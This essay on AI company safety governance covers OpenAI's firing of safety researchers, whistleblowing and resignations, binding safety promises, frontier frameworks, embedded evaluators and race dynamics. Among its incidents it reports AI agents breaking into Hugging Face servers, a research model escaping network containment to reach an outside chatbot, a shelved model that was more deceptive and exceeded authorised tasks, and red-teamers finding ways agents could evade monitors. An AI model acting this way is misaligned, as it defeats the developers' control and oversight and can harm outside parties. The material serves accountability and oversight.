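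Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

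They also denied leaking information for a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI's new models possibly being harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their own work and that they didn't know who the source was. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they couldn't respond.

OpenAI's account is much shorter. It first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust their work required. After the letter appeared, it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct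 with a number of violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no settled practice for an outside investigation that, in the researchers' words, "was without precedent". If so, Korbak could have followed his team's habits and still broken a written rule.

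Outsiders haven't seen the policy, the information or the findings of the investigation. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, argued that whether such drastic action was justified depends heavily on the kind of information, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Sending METR a training secret that it had no use for would be a serious breach, while sending it a log that it needed for the investigation might not be a breach. If several other employees did the same things and kept their jobs, the policy would look like a pretext.

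The researchers' roles don't settle the question either. Two of the three had worked on an embarrassing investigation, which looks suspicious, but people on that investigation also handled more sensitive information than most of their colleagues and talked to more outsiders, so they had more opportunities to break a rule. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for withholding the details, such as employees' privacy or a possible lawsuit. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing and doesn't help clear the company.

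The company had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a document on safety preparations, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that these details came only from Aschenbrenner's side.

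The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Even if OpenAI's findings are accurate and damning, its engineers can't see them. They know that a security guard walked out a colleague whose job was to talk to METR. Some will reasonably decide to talk to METR less. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company might use the dismissals as a reason to restrict outside evaluators. It has not done so outright, since in November it named METR as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. But evaluators inside the company still depend on staff who are willing to speak to them.

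### Writing the rules before the dispute

The letter's most practical request is for OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect the company as well, because it could point to the exact line that someone had crossed. Other companies could write theirs now, and the three accounts suggest what they should contain:

- Sort information in advance. Staff might be free to give a contracted evaluator failure counts and test transcripts, need approval to describe training methods, and never be allowed to share passwords or the model itself.
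- Name the person who approves exceptions, and keep the approval in writing. An executive's encouragement in a corridor is worth little to an employee once the executive has forgotten it or left.
- Provide for emergencies. An incident without precedent needs a temporary written rule within a day or two, and a later, stricter rule should not apply to what people did before it.
- Treat accidental access as an honest error if the person reports it promptly. If Wang's account is complete, dismissing her for it would teach colleagues to close the message and say nothing.
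- Review dismissals independently. Before the company dismisses anyone who raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator in the past year, someone outside that person's line of management should examine the evidence and hear their reply. The employee should get the reasons in writing.

The reviewer could also publish a one-sentence finding, such as "The evidence supports a serious breach unrelated to any safety concern". The remaining staff would learn far more from this than from a press statement, and it would reveal no secrets. It would be credible only if the reviewer had sometimes found against the company.

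Detailed rules can be abused too. A manager can search three years of messages for a technical breach by someone who has become inconvenient, and having more rules makes it more likely that the search will find one. An approver can also stall until an evaluator's deadline has passed, so a request that gets no answer within a day should go to the safety officer. No confidentiality rule should stop anyone from contacting a public authority. SB 53 already sets this rule for the people and dangers it covers.

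### Leaving or staying

Someone who has used every channel and still thinks the company is reckless can resign. Resigning used to be riskier at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements. Fortune (2024) quoted Kokotajlo describing a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

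In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for anonymous channels to the board and regulators, and for a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 now provides some of these protections for some employees in California, but it doesn't give anyone a right to warn the public.

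Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and that about 100 million people saw his posts. He gave up his equity to leave. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. The most notable reply came from a colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and not from the company's leadership. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

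David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had led the drafting of its current framework for severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He criticized the company's culture more than any missing rule. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the inevitable failures become more serious as the technology improves. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

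The case for leaving is that the public can learn something from a resignation that it can't learn from a company's own reports. Resigning requires a sacrifice, so it is harder to dismiss as talk, and Robinson's resignation carries extra weight because he wrote many of the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson and calls him principled and pragmatic, argued that people should take notice when someone like him decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside.

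Resigning costs some people more than others, however. 凤凰网 reported that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. They were partly sneering, but the information would be useful. Coxon's warning is more credible because he gave up money to make it. Someone who has already sold millions of dollars of shares risks much less, though their warning may still be true.

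Another weakness is that people who leave often can't reveal much. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories of the 2024 letter for offering few details about the recklessness they alleged. Confidentiality agreements explain some of that, but a general warning still gives a regulator little to investigate. The field also moves so fast that what a former insider knows goes out of date within months.

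The case for staying is that resignations remove the people a company most needs. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses its strongest critics. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 safety staff would insist on investigating the six failures. If ten of them resign and only two of their ten replacements would insist, the number falls to 22. If the resignations prompt the remaining staff to speak up, the number could rise instead.

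No study seems to have measured which effect is larger. Public evidence is biased towards leaving, because a resignation post can reach millions of people, while hardly anyone hears about an engineer who stayed and persuaded a director to delay by three weeks. But the promise of influence can also become an excuse for staying. People can always tell themselves that they will have more influence after the next promotion, and their salary and equity make this easy to believe.

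Whether to resign therefore depends a good deal on the person's position. Someone who can still delay a launch, or whose objections reach the board, probably does more good by staying. Someone whose objections are ignored, and who knows something the public doesn't, has a stronger reason to leave. It helps to write down in advance what would settle the matter, for example "I'll resign if the company launches without explaining these failures and the board won't discuss it". Before resigning, the person should raise the concern through the formal channel, keep a lawful record of the replies, and ask a lawyer what they can say afterwards.

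Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests that employees may not always have to choose between speaking out and staying. He publicly agreed with a damning criticism of his employer and kept working there. If a company lets its staff do that safely, the public can hear their warnings without the company losing the people who give them.

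## Writing company promises and checking whether they are kept

An engineer who objects to a launch because of her results is in a stronger position if her company has already publicly promised how it will respond to such results. She can hold her managers to that promise, and so can a regulator or a journalist. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, but most are worded so loosely that nobody can tell whether the companies have kept them.

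### The parts of a binding promise

In 2023 a group of AI companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could satisfy that by hiring two people, or by letting a team veto every launch. If it meant something close to the second, it could write this instead:

> If a model helps with a dangerous pathogen in three or more of 200 trials, we will not release it until we have explained the failures and fixed their causes. Only our safety officer, who does not report to the head of research or product, can lift this hold. Within 30 days we will publish the number of failed trials and the officer's reasons. An outside evaluator will check the raw test logs for every release and publish whether we kept this promise. If we broke it, our executives will lose their bonuses for the year.

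This version has six parts, and leaving out any of them would give the company a way round it:

| Part | In this promise | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific trigger | Three failures in 200 trials | Decide that the failures are too minor to count |
| Required action | No release until the company has explained and fixed them | "Review" the failures and launch on schedule |
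| Named decider | The safety officer | Leave the decision to whoever most wants to launch |
| Publication | Failure count and reasons within 30 days | Break the promise without outsiders knowing |
| Outside check | An evaluator reads the raw logs | Relabel failures as "ambiguous" before publishing the count |
| Cost | Executives' bonuses | Accept a few days of bad press |

The hardest part of the promise to write is the trigger, the test result that stops a launch, because test results are noisy. Suppose a model is tested in 200 trials, and a faulty grading program wrongly records a failure in 1 trial out of 500. If a single failure stopped a launch, the rule would stop about a third of harmless models. Requiring three failures cuts the false alarms to under 1%, but a model that gives dangerous help 1% of the time would then pass about two times in three. More testing reduces both errors.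 With 1,000 trials and a trigger of six failures, the rule would stop about 2% of harmless models and about 93% of the dangerous ones. The promise also has to fix the number of trials. Otherwise a company in a hurry could run only fifty, and a dangerous model would almost never fail six times.

The penalty for breaking a promise has to be large enough to deter the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, although according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a launch by three weeks and cost the company $50 million, and that one breach in ten is discovered. The expected fine for breaking the promise is then at most $100,000. The fine would have to be $500 million for the expected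 fine to match the $50 million saved. The threat of losing a bonus may deter people with far less money at stake, because those who make the decision bear the loss themselves.

Because fines of this kind depend on the company's own wording, they also give its lawyers a reason to prefer vague phrases such as "as appropriate". The EU's code of practice limits this by setting criteria that a signatory's framework has to meet.

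### The White House pledges

The pledge about safety teams was one of eight. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made the pledges in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies.

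The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing about its own products. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models and whether it offered rewards for reporting flaws. A company earned a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

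Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, to 83.3% for OpenAI. The average was 53.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect the pledges suited the first group's existing business practices better. If so, a high score may mean only that a company promised what it was already doing. The study had no baseline from before the pledges, so it can't show whether they changed anything.

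The vague wording also made scoring difficult. The scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. But two people who each awarded points about half the time would agree on about half the combinations by chance, so much of the text was evidently open to interpretation.

Some of the points are hard to take seriously. All 16 companies earned one for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a US government consortium, whether or not they told it anything about risks. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The point for empowering safety teams was much harder to get. It required a named team and published evidence that the team had adequate resources or authority.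 Only Google and Inflection qualified, which left out OpenAI, the top scorer.

Security of model weights had the worst results. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored 66.7%, and the other two must have earned one of the three available points each, for a total of 8 points out of 48. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their models, so a low score does not prove neglect. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

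Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done about each part of it. A useful report would also show which of those steps they were already taking before the promise.

### From Seoul to published frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks setting out in advance the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

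In a typical framework, the company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models, and when a model reaches a threshold, it adds safeguards against theft and misuse. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

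These frameworks vary a great deal in how firmly they commit the company. In the version METR examined, Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI described thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize", which is so loose a commitment that the company could hardly break it.

Companies have also reported on themselves. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its progress, including "strict access controls", tests in which insiders and outsiders try to break into its systems, and rewards for people who find flaws. Readers can confirm that the rewards exist, but they have to take the company's word for how strict the controls are.

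### How Anthropic and OpenAI have revised theirs

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In October 2024 it rebuilt the policy around capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals do, and separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also added regular public reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that a careful company that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful ones. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse this "walk-back".

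The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, set four levels of risk. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The 2025 version also drops persuasion from the risks tracked under the framework, and allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

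OpenAI revised its approach repeatedly in 2026. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and EU law. In August, after its agents had broken into servers at Hugging Face, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, with safeguards at every stage of training. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies use. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review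 before staff could use a research model and another before its release.

These revisions can reasonably be seen as learning. Companies wrote the first frameworks before the models they were meant to cover existed, so some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. OpenAI's experience is a good example, since a framework that focuses on release does little about a model that causes damage during training. A company that never revised its framework would still be relying on what people expected in 2023.

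The argument for calling this a retreat is that companies have weakened their most important promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. The institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also identified commitments that companies had weakened without a clear justification.

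The changes to the companies' promises to pause are better described as a retreat. If the companies had discovered that their thresholds measured the wrong thing, they could have replaced the thresholds and kept the promise to stop. Some instead made stopping depend on their competitors, even though they already had competitors in 2023. Anthropic may sincerely have changed its mind about whether pausing alone would help, and admitting that is better than keeping a written promise it no longer intends to honour. But anyone who relied on the original promise now has less protection.

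Companies should publish every change to their promises with the reason for it, because otherwise outsiders have trouble telling an honest adaptation from a weaker promise. They could also let stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones only after 90 days, and never loosen the rules for a model already in testing. This would prevent a company from raising its permitted failure rate from 2% to 5% a week before launching a model that fails in 3% of trials.

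### Scoring the text and scoring the company

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company said it would identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

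The benchmark is demanding because it holds a young industry to standards that other industries took decades to develop. But a company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and such a company would score 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, even though large companies already know how to employ them.

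Within governance, the evaluation scored risk culture and, separately, speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can raise worries without fear. xAI's framework received 75% for speak-up culture, which is high given that most companies scored low for risk culture as a whole. But the evaluation states that it checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that written commitments may not reflect practice.

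The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is meant to rate companies more broadly. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June and graded each company in each domain from A+ to F. The institute averaged their grades.

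| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

xAI failed overall and in governance, the domain that includes protection for whistleblowers. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. The earlier 75% and this F can both be fair, because xAI could write a good paragraph about speaking up without having a safety team for anyone to speak to. A job applicant who saw only the first score would get quite the wrong impression.

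The comparison is imperfect because the two assessments were about six months apart, the governance grade covers company structure as well as speaking up, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which left the reviewers with less evidence. Meta is a better example because the same reviewers looked at both its policy and its behaviour. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

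The index has its own biases. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company's grade therefore depends partly on its relationship with the institute. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Most of the evidence still comes from what companies choose to publish, so a company that behaves well in private may get little credit.

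A more direct way to rate conduct is to find occasions when keeping a promise would have been expensive and see what the company did.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

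A second failure followed on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

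IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for a run relied on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the fix and done more testing. It dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

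OpenAI was clearly reacting to events. It had lost control of a model, the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and reports that its agents had probed government websites appeared the same week as the announcement. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused. The pause was also short, lasting eleven days, or about 3% of a year.

Some details suggest that OpenAI's response was more than public relations, though outsiders can't confirm much of what the company reports. OpenAI stopped work well beyond the affected run and stated in advance what would have to happen before it resumed. It scrapped the run that had escaped and planned to train a fresh model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also set its strongest models to attack the new defences, and that they found further ways to break out. The company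 says it can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably better evidence of commitment, because the company acted on its own tests before the model had reached any customers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to release the model in October, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

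However, customers don't want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions, so the safe decision was also partly the profitable one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have lost only weeks of sales. Shelving a model that customers would have loved would be stronger evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

Another case attracted less attention but comes closest to a written promise working as intended. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first model to do so. The framework required safeguards during the development of Critical models, and OpenAI added them. The weakness is that OpenAI itself judged whether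 the model had reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

Continuing costs may be a better sign of commitment than pauses, because a company has to keep paying them after public attention fades. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. If it still spends that much in a year with no recent incident, outsiders will have better reason to believe that its priorities changed.

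### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need to see such things to judge them properly. Until recently, external evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn about these by testing the finished model.

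Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR would have access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

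A METR report from the following month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its conclusion and say that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

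Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would offer employee-level access too. On 16 November the company announced four arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
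| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these projects in more detail. Under the terms of Apollo's project, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect what it could conclude.

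A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her manager relabelled three failed trials as "ambiguous". Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, perhaps by finding the original transcripts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over testimony against it, and the autumn's dismissals may already have made staff wary of talking.

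These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he considered the original commitment unmet and thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo was able to disclose this because it had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions it works under.

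Even limited access can be useful. Before these pilots, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and METR published the results as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors, and learned that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the tests began. In August OpenAI announced that it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs involving tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

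The evaluators' main weakness is that they work at the company's invitation. None of these agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a launch, and a pilot of six weeks or four months can end before the next difficult decision. A company that wants outsiders to believe its promises should offer terms that last at least through its next two major releases, let a third party settle disputes over redactions, and allow the evaluator to publish a list of everything it asked for and didn't get. To check the promise about 200 trials, an evaluator would need only the raw logs, the release date and the safety officer's written decision, which is far less access than most of these pilots already involve.

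## Gaining commitment across rival companies

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it feared that less careful rivals would take the lead. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, but that isn't a reason to dismiss it. One company's caution doesn't make its competitors careful, and if a rival's model causes a catastrophe, the careful company and its customers suffer too.

### Two companies in a race

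Suppose two companies are racing to build the same powerful system. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each company can be careful or rush:

| Choices | Risk of disaster | A's chance of winning the race | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 50% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 20% | 80% | 64 | 16 |
| Both rush | 30% | 50% | 35 | 35 |

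Each value is the chance of winning, times the chance of avoiding disaster, times 100. If only Company A rushes, it gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.

A does better by rushing whether B is careful (64 against 47.5) or rushes (35 against 16). The same is true for B, so both rush and get 35, although both could have had 47.5 at a sixth of the risk if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

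We can now model some safety commitment in each company by subtracting 18 from its payoff for rushing. This reduction might reflect the founders' consciences or the loss of engineers who would resign. Rushing against a careful rival is then worth 46, less than the 47.5 from being careful, so two careful companies have no reason to change. But against a rival that rushes, rushing is worth 17 and being careful only 16. If the companies each expect the other to rush, both will rush, even though both would be better off if both were careful.

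With these numbers, a company whose inner cost is 18 should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will be. If its inner cost is 17, it needs to be 80% sure. Below 16.5 no amount of trust is enough, and above 19 the company will be careful whatever its rival does. So moderate commitment works only when each company has credible evidence that the other is committed. A small penalty can also make up for missing trust. If a regulator or insurer adds a penalty of 2 to the inner cost of 18, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

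One company's commitment reduces the risk of disaster even if its rival has none. If A would never rush and B has no reluctance to do so, the risk is 20% instead of 30%. But A then wins only one race in five, so the world will probably get B's rushed system, and A's investors may not accept those odds for long.

Each company needs credible evidence that the other is careful, because both will say they are careful whether or not they are. This is a good reason to let outside evaluators into a company. Anthropic's chief executive made the same argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

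### What the published models assume

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1 it values that victory no more than a disaster.

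Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The other team can win if its safety level is more than 0.1 below the leader's. If enmity is total, it will undercut the leader in this way whenever it can, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level at 0.1 or lower. The chance of disaster is then 90%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level to 0.2.

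The two-company example gives a similar result. If each company valued a rival's safe victory at 60 instead of 0, being careful would become the best response to a careful rival, even without any inner penalty for carelessness (a payoff of 76, against 73.6 for being careless). People who want rivals to cooperate therefore have a reason to discourage others from portraying competitors as villains.

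Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams can make the race more dangerous, and so can more information. When teams know one another's capabilities, those in a close race cut back more on safety. The lesson about credible knowledge still holds, because it concerns a different kind of information. A company that learns its rival is three weeks behind has a reason to hurry, but it can relax if it learns that the rival has kept its promise to investigate failures. Evaluators who publish both kinds of information should probably be more careful about what they reveal of companies' capabilities.

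In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han and colleagues simulated many developers who copy the most successful strategies. Developers could pledge to act safely or make no pledge, and their peers or an institution punished those who broke one. Penalising all risk-taking sometimes blocked fast work that would have benefited society. Voluntary pledges, with penalties for breaking them, led to good outcomes in all the short races the researchers considered.

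Both models simplify the problem. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and no agreements between teams. Han and colleagues assume that others can detect and punish a broken pledge, but AI companies currently lack ways to do either. The developers in their model also learn by copying each other over many rounds, while a handful of real companies might get only one chance at the most dangerous step. The models help identify what a scheme between rivals needs, but their percentages are not forecasts.

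### How nuclear operators policed one another

Within nine months of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. The sociologist Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors work for other operators, so they know what a badly run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They watch people work as well as check documents. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It tells the chief executives of all the member companies the results at a private meeting, so an executive with a poor grade has to hear it in front of peers who fully understand what it means.

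A poor grade also costs money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident's damage to the public exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, as adjusted for inflation in 2023. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

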